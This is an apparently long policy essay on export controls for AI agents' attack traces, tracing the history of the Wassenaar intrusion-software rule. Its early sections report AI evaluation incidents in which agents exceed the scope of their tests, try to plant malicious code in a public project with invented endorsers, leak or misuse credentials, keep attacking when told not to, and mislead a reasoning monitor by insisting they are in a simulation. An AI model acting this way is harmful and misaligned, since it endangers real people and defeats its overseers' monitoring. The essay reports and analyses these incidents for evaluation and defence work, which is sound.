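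Three other models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and two that AISI had set to reason at high effort hardly reasoned. One gave up on a task in a long letter that began "My dearest friend". The labelling model almost never labelled the newest model from each developer as refusing or giving up, but a phrase search found a refusal in 10% of one of these models' transcripts and a usage-policy flag in 31%. AISI acknowledges that its reading followed no strict protocol and that it accepted the labelling model's output as accurate.

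AISI published these findings without the transcripts or the models' names. Other evaluators could still learn what to look for in their own records, but they could not check AISI's interpretation of the transcripts. The institute also releases some of its tools for this work. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) is an open-source program that turns a long transcript into an interactive report, so reviewers can check an automated judgement against the passage behind it.

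Later work made more of its evidence public. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners for four kinds of fault: exposed answers, broken tools, answers an agent could guess, and unclear answer formats. The scanners found faults in five widely used benchmarks, and people confirmed them. Human reviewers would have struggled to find some of them unaided. The team reused 80 existing transcripts from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, and published a collection covering 11 evaluations.

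Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts an audit needs. If people find no instance of a fault in about 75 transcripts, or a scanner finds none in about 120, they can conclude that the fault affects fewer than 5% of runs. An outside auditor therefore needs only a modest sample of the archive, but the sample should contain full transcripts. In an earlier project they describe, adding full transcripts raised the share of known flaws found by an auditing program from 83.3% to 91.7%. The gain was inconsistent on a second benchmark, where only summaries were available.

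Evaluators discover some faults late, which is a reason to keep traces as well as share them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the official code for one benchmark included an agent whose instructions contained examples from the test. The team discovered this in its logs after finishing its evaluation of the agent.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. Agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI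 cybertesting incident* (2026) places the Mythos 5 actions in nine of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Network monitoring raised the alarm, and UK AISI stopped every run within an hour. Over the following days, it established what had happened and how far it went by scanning and reading the full set of transcripts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

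Anthropic made a much larger search after its own models broke into real systems during tests. It first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a fourth, which came to light only because Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts chosen more widely and found nothing else as severe.

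Closer reading also changed Anthropic's explanation of its incidents. In July, the company had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question for the AISI incident. The researchers took the transcript up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary of its earlier work, and let the model continue against a simulated internet. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, the model still attacked in every sample. When asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section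 telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A score would have revealed none of this, but the transcript alone would not have been enough either, because the researchers also had to run the model with its cyber safeguards off.

The same transcripts were hazardous for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. The agents had looked up real developers and written to them. iTnews reports that one agent published its own GitHub login details so that other agents could use the account. In one incident Anthropic investigated, the model used credentials leaked from an outside computer to enter a security company's database. In another, it downloaded a real company's user data in bulk. An unedited trace of such a run can expose people who never agreed to take part in a test.

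AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers at each organisation analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted ones. Published excerpts were similarly redacted. For example, a diagram from AISI's technical report, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, replaces the names of people and accounts with placeholders. Anthropic also released the transcript of one of its own incidents for others to study. Export licences would protect the people in such records poorly, because whether a licence is required depends on which country or foreign national receives the file, and a leaked password is just as dangerous when the recipient is domestic.

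### Building defences

Traces could help defenders write detection rules, which are patterns of commands or network traffic that trigger an alert. AISI's Tor alarm worked this way. Of the steps Milner and colleagues labelled, 52% gathered information about the target and 15% carried out the exploit, so defenders may have more chances to notice an agent before it attacks than while it does. But the agents in those exercises had no defenders to hide from, and an agent attacking a guarded network might behave more quietly. Milner and colleagues did not test whether rules built from their traces would catch a real intruder.

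The evidence is better for monitors, programs (often other AI models) that watch an agent for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic tested several against its incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic needed the trace to learn this but did not have to share it with anyone else.

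*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* makes a broader case for offensive research. It argues that security has long depended on a shortage of skilled attackers, and that agents end that shortage. An attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply will profit even if most attempts fail. Filtered training data, refusals and access limits do not stop someone who controls an open-weight model. The paper concludes that attacks by agents are inevitable and that defenders need their own offensive agents to predict how those attacks will work.

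The claim about open-weight models has held up well. The best agent in the paper's table of leading results scored 28.9% on CyberGym when the paper appeared in February 2026, and open-weight models have since passed 80%. The claim that better attacks lead to better defence is less well supported. Finding a flaw helps defenders only when somebody writes a fix and users install it, and slow patching already accounts for much of the damage from known flaws. The paper predicts that agents will speed up repair as well, but it does not measure whether repair would keep pace.

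Its demanding safeguards would keep offensive agents in audited, isolated ranges with tamper-evident logs, and developers would release them in stages according to measured ability. Researchers would turn the traces into patches and regression tests (tests that check whether a repaired flaw has come back), and would release only agents that detect and repair flaws. Practice fell well short of this in the July incident, because AISI had left its range open to the internet. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of tamper-evident logs. Regression tests also carry a risk, since they often contain the input that triggers the flaw and can therefore reveal part of the attack before all users have patched.

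The paper defends making offensive agents and traces but does not propose publishing the traces. This matters for export control because a reader could accept the whole argument and still want every attack trace to stay inside the range. The case for open release also requires that people no evaluator would have invited will find things that invited people miss. The paper supports this only indirectly, by noting that records of complex real attacks are hard to obtain, which makes defensive agents harder to train.

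### Who needs to see the trace

Several of these uses require sharing traces with only a few vetted readers. Incident investigators need the full record, and usually the model too. A software vendor needs the exploit to write a patch, but its customers need only the patch. Monitor builders can use their own organisation's traces or a partner's. Auditors can even check for unearned successes in private if the public trusts them.

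Other benefits do depend on public release. Kirgis and colleagues based their list of threats partly on public logs, and Mohl and colleagues reused an existing set of transcripts. Both teams included AISI staff and might have obtained some traces privately, but public logs let people without that connection check the findings. Public traces also guard against the shared interest of a developer that wants to sell a model and an evaluator that relies on the developer for access. When Anthropic gave its first explanation in July, most readers had to take it on trust.

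Outsiders can learn something without traces. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* publishes volunteers' reports of agent activity on the public internet, including attempts by several models to get past bot checks during benchmark runs. But these observers see only what reaches public websites, and in one case they could not identify the model or its operator.

Most of the research that benefits from public traces uses exercises or ordinary programming tasks, whose traces offer attackers little. A licence rule limited to working exploits for unpatched flaws would barely affect this research, but a rule covering all trajectories would affect much of it, at least where researchers share files before publication.

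A licence rule might hinder vetted sharing more than publication, because the US exclusion for published information does not cover vetted sharing. The July investigation relied on British and American researchers reading the same transcripts. If those transcripts had been controlled and no exception had applied, the American researchers might have needed a licence to send their annotated copies back to London, or to show them to some of their own foreign staff. Tiered access schemes, which give more sensitive material to fewer people, would run into the same problem whenever a trusted reader was foreign. The harm from a licence rule therefore depends heavily on whether it exempts evaluators and incident responders.

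The hardest cases are results like those on Zero Energy, where outsiders can't repeat the runs and the traces may contain unpublished techniques. A second evaluator with access could check how much the misconfigured router helped the agents. Everyone else would still have to rely on what the two evaluators chose to report.

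## The Wassenaar intrusion software rule, its critics and its carve-outs

Governments have already tried to license hacking tools without obstructing the people who repair software. In December 2013, the 41 states then in the Wassenaar Arrangement added items related to intrusion software to their dual-use list. Security researchers objected that the wording covered their daily work. The United States abandoned its first attempt to apply the controls, and the members amended the wording in 2017. Much of the dispute was about explanations of how to build an attack, and trajectories consist largely of such material.

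### Spyware for repressive governments

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the archives of fallen governments revealed that Western companies had sold those governments surveillance technology. Privacy International, a British charity, and other groups pressed the British government to restrict such sales, as Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). One product that worried them was the spyware system FinFisher. Just Security reports that its maker marketed it to secret police as a way to install spyware unseen through weaknesses in software updates.

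Britain proposed the entries on intrusion software. France proposed an entry for systems that monitor whole networks, after the French company Amesys supplied one to Gaddafi's Libya. Human rights are not a formal ground for listing an item under Wassenaar, but they plainly helped motivate both governments.

Internal documents leaked in July 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, listed customers in about 45 countries, including Bahrain, Ethiopia, Russia and Sudan. Privacy International told the US government that month that Hacking Team had faced no export restrictions before the new rule. The company believed it now needed individual licences for sales outside the Wassenaar states, because the European Union had applied the rule since January.

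### How the 2013 text works

The rule defines intrusion software, then controls other items with a stated connection to it. To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". These include address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory so that attackers cannot predict their locations. The software must also take or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that it runs instructions supplied from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking one's own devices.

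The Wassenaar rule requires a licence for systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and for the technology to develop it, but not for intrusion software itself. Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* sorts the products of FinFisher and Hacking Team into these categories.

| Category | FinFisher example | Licence needed under the 2013 text? |
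|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | FinSpy, the program on the target's phone or computer | No |
| Software that operates or communicates with it | FinSpy Agent and FinSpy Master, the customer's side of the system | Yes |
| Software or equipment that delivers it | FinFly Web, which infects over a network, and FinUSB, which infects a device by direct connection | Yes |
| Technology for developing it | Technical schematics or technical assistance | Yes |

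The drafters left the spyware itself uncontrolled for practical reasons. Antivirus companies and researchers constantly send each other samples of malicious software, and a licence requirement would have slowed these exchanges. British officials also pointed out that if spyware were controlled, a person with an infected phone might break export law by crossing a border.

Two general exemptions narrowed the rule further. One covers software that is in the public domain, or that is sold to anyone through ordinary retail channels and can be used without much help from the seller. The other covers technology that is in the public domain or is basic scientific research. The rule's technology entry was also narrow because it covered only development, while technology entries on the Wassenaar lists usually cover production and use as well.

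*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes the rule as implicitly related to vulnerabilities and exploits, which export controls had not previously regulated. Many exploits meet the definition of intrusion software and so need no licence, but an unpublished explanation of how to write one may need a licence.

### Why a bug report could need a licence

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a browser made by a company in Oslo. She writes a short program that uses the flaw to open the Windows calculator, a standard, harmless way to prove that an attacker could run anything. The program is intrusion software because it defeats the browser's memory protection and makes the browser run outside instructions, but she can send it to Oslo without a licence.

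She also writes two pages explaining how she made the attack work reliably despite the protection, and how the same method could work on similar flaws. These pages are technology for developing intrusion software. They are exempt if she and the company intend to publish them, but if the pages are to stay private, perhaps because some customers cannot update quickly, she needs a licence under a strict reading of the rule.

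The two pages may be the most useful part of her report. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, explained that software companies give low priority to flaws that existing protections already block. They most need to know which attacks get past those protections, and how. A company that receives only the attack program has to work out the method itself, and it may issue a patch that stops that one program without fixing the underlying weakness.

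The rule's drafters had not meant it to cover security researchers. After speaking to some of them, Privacy International reported in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that neither vulnerability reports nor zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, would need a licence. That was correct for the exploits themselves, but Privacy International later acknowledged that anyone who sent a foreign company a design plan for an exploit that met the rule's definition of intrusion software would need a licence, unless an exemption for publication or research applied.

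### The US proposal of May 2015

The United States published its version for comment on 20 May 2015. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. It covered penetration-testing products, which security staff use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. It also covered technology, including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices", which describes much of what a commercial security laboratory does.

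The proposal was stricter than the text the Wassenaar states had agreed. It removed the exemption for mass-market software, which BIS said was consistent with its encryption rules. British officials had counted on that exemption to protect researchers' tools, most of which they believed were open source or freely on sale. BIS also planned to deny export licenses by default for any item with zero-day or "rootkit" capability. A rootkit is, roughly, software that hides inside a system and changes how it behaves, but neither term had an agreed technical meaning and BIS did not define them.

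BIS expected to soften the rule in practice by looking favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, commercial partners in friendly countries and four allied governments, and by issuing broad licences to some types of customer. It said it did not know how the rule would affect businesses, and asked them how many more licences they would need and whether their research would suffer.

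The proposed rule received almost 300 comments. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the criticism under three headings: the entries were broader than intended, the licensing burden on legitimate work was heavy, and the control on development technology could cripple research. During the comment period, BIS published a long list of questions and answers. The answers often narrowed the rule but sometimes confirmed the critics' fears.

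### Definitions that covered ordinary software

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues criticized the definition before the US proposal appeared, in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014). They argued that changing a program's execution path is a basic software engineering technique. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts and redirects a running program's instructions. Developers use it for debugging and patching, and malware authors use it too. BlackICE, the first commercially successful personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system in much the same way.

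Critics were also concerned about the word "generation". Researchers were building programs that write exploits automatically, because a working exploit proves that a bug is dangerous and should be fixed first. These programs are designed to generate intrusion software. Bratus later made a similar point about "communication". Defenders run captured malware on isolated test machines and exchange messages with it to learn what it does, so the software for those machines is specially designed to communicate with intrusion software.

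BIS replied that the rule would not cover ordinary tools because a controlled item had to be "specially designed" for its role. It said the rule excluded antivirus software and automatic updaters, and that it knew of no defensive products the rule would cover besides penetration-testing tools. Anderson, who supported the controls, also said that BlackICE and antivirus products fell outside the definition.

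The critics probably overstated their case about Detours. Redirecting a program's instructions meets only half of the definition. The software must also evade monitoring or defeat a protection, and a library can redirect instructions without doing either. Malware test machines and exploit generators are stronger examples. Their whole purpose is to handle intrusion software, so the reply about special design does not apply to them.

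Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which they defined as software that sends out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the computer's user. Spyware must send back what it finds to be useful to a government, but most research tools don't need to send data out this way. The proposal would have covered FinFisher but not an exploit that takes over a server without sending any data out, so it would be a poor model for controlling attack traces.

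### Leverage over researchers

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher living in Switzerland, worried more about what a government could demand in return for granting licences than about refusals. He sometimes carried working exploits across borders to work on them with colleagues. He argued that a vague law against something researchers do routinely lets a government ignore the offence until it wants a favour.

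Dullien gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher reports browser flaws to an American company and collects the rewards. His country's intelligence service then tells him he has been breaking export law. It offers to make future permission easy to get if he gives it each exploit three months before anyone else. Dullien concluded that such a rule would push researchers towards selling to their own governments or working for defence contractors, and would help governments obtain surveillance tools.

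BIS stated repeatedly that the rule did not control exploits and that sending one abroad would need no licence, even if the software's maker did not know about the flaw. That answers part of Dullien's argument, since he treated the exploits themselves as controlled. But his researcher would still have needed permission to share unpublished explanations, and BIS confirmed that it could ask a licence applicant for the source code that carried out the controlled function. BIS also said it expected few or no applications for products with zero-day capabilities, but Dullien's scenario required only one researcher with a valuable exploit.

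### Delays to disclosure and bug bounties

Software companies depend on outside researchers to report flaws, and many pay them through bug bounties. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, reported that the company had paid more than $4 million in bounties to researchers around the world. They estimated that the proposed rule would force Google to request thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because it could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and conversations about flaws. They wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the company that can fix it.

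Four members of Congress also pointed out, in a letter quoted by SecurityWeek, that researchers often send reports to a shared address, such as a company's security mailbox, and cannot know who will open them. If the reader is a foreign national, the message could be a deemed export even when the company is American. Harley Geiger of Rapid7 warned that researchers might need licences to share exploit code across borders, a practice he called a routine part of finding and fixing flaws.

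BIS made clear that a researcher could privately send exploit code and information about the flaw itself to a foreign company without a licence. But it acknowledged that sending information about how to develop the exploit with a private report might require a licence if nobody intended to publish that information. Martin and Willis doubted even the assurance about flaws because they believed that information about a flaw's causes could sometimes be controlled.

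The line was no clearer for collections of exploits. BIS confirmed that an exploit toolkit specially designed to generate intrusion software would need a licence. But Bratus noted that a toolkit may be little more than a set of exploits with a simple script for customising them. Under the proposed rule, a researcher could have sent each exploit abroad without a licence but might have needed one for the set.

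### Sharing inside a company or laboratory

The large security companies Symantec and FireEye argued that the definition covered legitimate products that hook into a system to protect it, and that the rule would make it harder to share information about vulnerabilities. Google objected that its engineers should be able to share information about intrusion software wherever they worked. For a company with offices in 20 countries, discussing an attack internally could involve 20 exports.

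Bratus's comment includes an example from Iván Arce, a co-founder of the security company Core Security. The foreign subsidiary of an American company wants to know whether any of its 3,000 devices are exposed to a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters has Canvas, a commercial testing tool with an exploit for that flaw. Headquarters can apply for a licence to send Canvas abroad and wait, possibly for weeks, while attackers use the flaw. It can instead run the test from the United States, but that probably means lowering some of the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic in, and it may need a licence anyway.

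BIS conceded the main point in its published answers, confirming that the proposal had no exception for transfers within a company. The broad licences it expected to issue might have helped large firms, but a firm would still have had to apply for one.

Universities had a similar problem even when nobody left the country. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and manufacturers often gave his group access to their equipment only under confidentiality agreements. Because these agreements rule out publication, the exemption for published research would not apply, and a conversation with a student could count as a deemed export. Specialists who teach exploitation techniques in paid courses at security conferences had the same problem, because they do not usually publish their course materials.

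### The supporters' case

Supporters argued that the rule covered a small and recognisable trade. Anderson found that the controlled products had little use outside police and intelligence work, and that their makers sold them almost entirely to governments. Such products also need continuing updates and technical support, so a vendor can usually tell who is using them and where, which makes licence conditions easier to enforce than for most software. Licensing also leaves a record of who sold what to whom, which is useful even when the government approves the sale.

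They did not claim that this would end the trade, since companies outside the Wassenaar states could still sell spyware. They argued that spyware from member states was often more sophisticated than the alternatives, and that governments should at least review a sale before the spyware reached a repressive state.

Most of these supporters nevertheless opposed the US proposal. Privacy International wrote in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the proposal lacked strong, clear protections for research. In its comment, the charity asked BIS to list exempt activities in the rule itself, because it did not consider published answers or telephone advice authoritative enough. It wanted the licence requirement to apply only when an exporter knew that a government might use the item for surveillance. It admitted that this test would be hard to enforce,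 but thought it workable because most surveillance companies openly sell only to governments.

Anderson (2015), in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, joined five organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in a similar request. They argued from the leaked Hacking Team emails that the information exploit brokers had sent the company to market their exploits was not substantially different from a report of a critical vulnerability. The two differed mostly in the buyer and the contract. A purely technical definition would therefore either miss the brokers or cover the people reporting flaws.

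The same comment questioned requiring a licence for explanations but not for exploits. A skilled reader can usually work out a technique from a working exploit and replace the harmless part of a demonstration with code that takes over the machine. If so, the licence requirement would inconvenience a researcher who wrote a helpful report while withholding little from a buyer who already had the exploit.

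By July 2015, the two sides disagreed less than the volume of criticism suggested. Bratus, too, urged BIS to narrow the rule to the surveillance software that had prompted it. The harder disagreement was over whether the Wassenaar states had to rewrite the text. Anderson and the five organisations thought BIS could solve the problems with a better US rule within the agreed language, but Google thought only the Wassenaar states could solve them.

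### The changes of December 2017

The US government eventually came to agree with Google. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls at that year's meetings. Removal needed the consent of the 40 other members, more than half of which belonged to the European Union and already applied the rule. The December 2016 meeting agreed to only minor changes. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who advised the US delegation, called the result disappointing but expected the talks to continue. A year later, the members agreed to three significant amendments.

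The first changed the description of the controlled systems and software. The 2013 text covered anything specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. The new text replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which describes how a spyware operator sends orders to infected devices. This largely met the objection about malware test machines, which communicate with malicious software but do not usually command it. "Generation" and "delivery" remained, so the new wording did little to exempt automatic exploit generators or commercial testing tools such as Canvas.

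The second amendment excluded technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. The researcher in Boston could now send her two pages to Oslo without a licence, whether or not anyone planned to publish them. The exclusion addressed most of the objections that Google, Rapid7 and the members of Congress had raised about reporting flaws. It also helped multinational firms whose staff were dealing with an attack. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed it because investigators who dismantle botnets (networks of hijacked computers) need to share the tools that criminals use to control them, and he had feared that the old wording would hinder this.

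The exclusion applies to technology but not to software, so a botnet's control program would seem to remain under the software entry even if an investigator's notes about it do not. It also depends on why people share the information. A course on exploitation techniques discloses no particular flaw and responds to no incident. The same is true of two researchers developing a general method together, or a company sharing attack research with its foreign staff before any attack. Hinck observed that the list defined disclosure and incident response as processes for sharing information but did not explain how the exemptions applied to particular kinds of item.

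The third amendment excluded software that is specially designed for, and limited to, providing basic updates and upgrades with the authorisation of the system's owner or operator. BIS had already stated in 2015 that the rule did not cover automatic updaters. Bratus had replied that it did cover some, especially those that outside companies write for old industrial systems whose makers no longer support them. Such a tool may have to defeat the original program's protections to repair it. The amendment wrote the exclusion for updaters into the rule, but did not extend it to other software that changes how programs run.

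None of the three changes altered the definition of intrusion software, which Bratus and colleagues had mainly criticized. The changes reduced the number of ordinary activities for which a researcher might need permission, but they did not remove Dullien's concern. The members also added a note preserving each government's right to check compliance. The US version lets BIS request information about items that the exclusion has freed from control, so a researcher who relies on the disclosure exclusion may still have to explain the research to the government.

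The United States did not add the amended text to its regulations until 2021, when it also created a broad licence exception for cybersecurity items.

### What the wording would mean for trajectories

A regulator can identify a product to license, such as FinFly Web, because it has a maker, a sales brochure and a short list of customers. But a licence requirement for information about developing an attack applies to anyone who explains how an attack works, and defenders need such explanations as much as attackers do. The 2017 exclusion protected two kinds of exchange between defenders and left many others under the rule.

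Most of a trajectory is closer to an explanation than to a product. In the invented run on a company network, the working exploit (piece 4) would count as intrusion software if it defeated a protection, but the 2013 approach would not require a licence for it. The agent's delivery program (piece 5) would probably need one. A new rule that copied the phrase "technology for the development" could also cover much of the reasoning, commands and outputs (pieces 2 and 3), because they record how the agent developed the attack.

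Such a rule would restrict the wrong material. It would allow a working exploit for an unpatched flaw to be exported without a licence, but require one for the surrounding record that auditors need. A better argument for controlling the reasoning and commands is that large sets of traces are useful for training models, but the 2013 text was not drafted with that risk in mind.

The disclosure exclusion would cover only some of the exchanges that evaluators need. An evaluator who sends a trace to a software company to get a flaw fixed is disclosing a vulnerability. The British and American researchers who read the same transcripts after the July 2026 incident were probably responding to a cyber incident. But the exclusion would not cover a second evaluator who wants the trace to check a score, or a researcher who wants to study how the agent chose its targets, because neither is repairing anything.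 A rule for trajectories would need to exempt evaluation explicitly.

Defining the dangerous content directly, for example as a working exploit for a flaw that most users have not patched, would also be safer than controlling information about developing attacks in general. The supporters' proposal to consider the recipient and the intended use could narrow the rule further, but it would be harder to enforce than it was for spyware. A spyware company knows its customers and can stop sending them updates. Someone who receives a trace needs no updates or support, and can pass on a copy without the evaluator finding out.

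## What the intrusion software controls stopped and what they cost

The European Union has applied the intrusion software rule since December 31, 2014 (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019, *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*). The United States has applied its own version only since January 2022. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Europe, which is also home to about half of the companies that make spyware and similar tools. The evidence consists of the histories of two companies, some incomplete licensing figures and a few cases of people withholding research.

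### Hacking Team's licence

Italy restricted Hacking Team before the EU rule began. In March 2014, Privacy International asked the Italian government to require a licence for all the company's exports, citing evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using its spyware. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* recounts that the ministry agreed, using a "catch-all" power to require licences for items not on any control list. Hacking Team warned officials that the requirement could destroy the company. Privacy International's account corrects its July 2015 statement to the US government that the company faced no restrictions before the EU rule.

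After the EU rule took effect, Italy treated Hacking Team more leniently. In April 2015, the ministry gave the company a global licence, which allows many sales without separate approval. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* lists the 46 countries the licence covered, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The company still had to report where its exports went. The leak of its customer list that July had no visible effect on the licence.

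The ministry revoked the global licence in the spring of 2016. Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder* relays a Financial Times report that the ministry cited "changed political circumstances" in several of the company's markets. Italy was then in a dispute with Egypt over the murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher. The company could still sell abroad, but it again had to apply for approval case by case. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reports that the company's spokesman expected it to receive approvals. The only cancelled contract in Privacy International's account was with Sudan, and Hacking Team cancelled it after UN investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur questioned the company.

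The case is weak evidence that adding spyware to a control list stops sales, since Italy used its new powers to approve exports to 46 countries at once. It is better evidence that licensing lets a government withdraw permission to export when its politics change.

### The FinFisher prosecution

The rule had a clearer effect on FinFisher, but only after several years. Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023) reports that the Munich prosecutor alleges the group's managers never applied for German export licences. According to WorldECR (2023), a trade journal, the prosecutor also alleges that they ran the business from Munich while putting the paperwork for many foreign sales through a company in Bulgaria. A €5.04 million contract from January 2015, the first month of the EU rule, covered surveillance software, hardware, technical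 support and training for Turkey. DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) identifies the buyer as the Turkish secret services.

In the summer of 2017, FinFisher's spyware appeared on a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign website. A prosecutor opened an investigation in July 2019, authorised searches in Germany and Romania in October 2020 and later seized the FinFisher companies' accounts. FinFisher then had to stop trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022, according to the Berlin legal group ECCHR. The prosecutor charged four former managers in May 2023. The investigation had put the company out of business before any court ruled on the allegations.

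This is the best evidence that the rule achieved something, because without a licence requirement the managers could not have broken one. But the rule did not stop the sale, and the alleged scheme did not require moving to an unregulated country, since Bulgaria applied the same EU rule.

Prosecutors can also use other laws against surveillance companies. A Paris court indicted four executives of the French company Amesys in 2021 for complicity in torture, over sales to Libya and Egypt that began before the rule existed. The executives deny the charges.

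### Licences granted and refused

EU governments received 18 applications to export intrusion software in 2024. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications for surveillance technology of all kinds that year, including 233 for systems that intercept telecommunications. Governments issued 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 issued and 20 refused in 2023. The report does not divide the refusals by type of item, so anywhere from 0 to 13 of the 2024 refusals could have been for intrusion software.

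Governments refused licences in about 4% of their 2024 decisions on surveillance technology. For other dual-use items, they reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences, a refusal rate below 3%. Officials may be slightly stricter about surveillance technology, but they approve nearly all applications. The low rate could mean that officials are lenient, or that companies do not apply for sales they expect officials to refuse. The figures also leave out companies that never apply.

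For *Looking the Other Way* (2026), Human Rights Watch tried to find out which technology went to which country. It requested licensing data from all 27 EU countries and received it from nearly half of those that had reported to the Commission. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain declined, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026). The data included exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan in 2022, and of interception systems from Poland to Rwanda in 2023. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that it obscures the destination of each technology because so few companies export these items that fuller figures might identify the exporters.

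Human Rights Watch concludes that the Wassenaar listing was an important first step but has done little to restrict sales. Bromley and Maletta (2025) are more positive in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, finding that export controls and sanctions together have produced significant results. In their view, controls have given governments a shared definition of the riskiest tools, a record of who exports them and a basis for prosecution. Both assessments can be right, because the rule requires exporters to ask permission but doesn't tell governments when to refuse it, so a government can keep good records of sales it should have blocked.

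The rule also covers only part of the market. Bromley and Maletta count 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware and other surveillance tools, 51% of them in Europe. Forty-three states have promised to use export controls to keep such tools from enabling human rights abuses, but only 68% of the companies are based in those states. NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus spyware, is based in Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member.

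A company can avoid the rule by selling from a country outside the arrangement, but some have had little need to because a member country licensed their exports. Circles, a phone-tracking company formerly affiliated with NSO Group, is based in Bulgaria. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch reported that Bulgaria had licensed exports of Circles' products between 2018 and 2023, although the organisation did not know whether Circles had used the licences.

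### Research held back

The loudest American warnings were about the May 2015 proposal, which never took effect. The Register's *The weapons pact threatening IT security research* quotes Jonathan Zdziarski, a forensics specialist, who predicted that many independent researchers would stop contributing if they feared prosecution for sharing knowledge. Katie Moussouris, who later advised the US delegation, noted that some researchers were too young to apply for a licence. She also feared that the rules would drive people into underground markets. Some researchers may have been more cautious while the proposal was pending, but these predictions are not evidence of what harm the Wassenaar rule did.

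Better evidence should come from places that applied the 2013 text before its amendment in December 2017. One case is Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into phones and the organisers report the flaws to the manufacturers. In September 2015, the American company HP, which ran the contest, withdrew from that year's event in Tokyo because import and export licences were difficult to obtain. This is fairly strong evidence, because a company with good legal advice withdrew from a specific event and gave the rule as its reason. The concern was also realistic, since contestants hand over unpublished explanations of their attacks, which the 2013 text covered.

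But no government had refused HP a licence when it withdrew, and the contest returned to Tokyo in 2016, before the amendment. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure would now cover much of what the contestants hand over. The case shows that the original wording temporarily disrupted legitimate work, but not that the current wording does.

The second case is weaker evidence. In 2015, a British student cut the exploits from the published version of a dissertation about defeating a Microsoft security tool, citing the Wassenaar rule. The rule did not require a licence for exploits themselves, and it exempted technology in the public domain, so the student could probably have published everything. The university's ethics requirements may also have played a part. The case still counts against the rule, because a confusing rule can discourage people it does not cover. But it is only one dissertation,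 and clearer official guidance might have prevented the omission.

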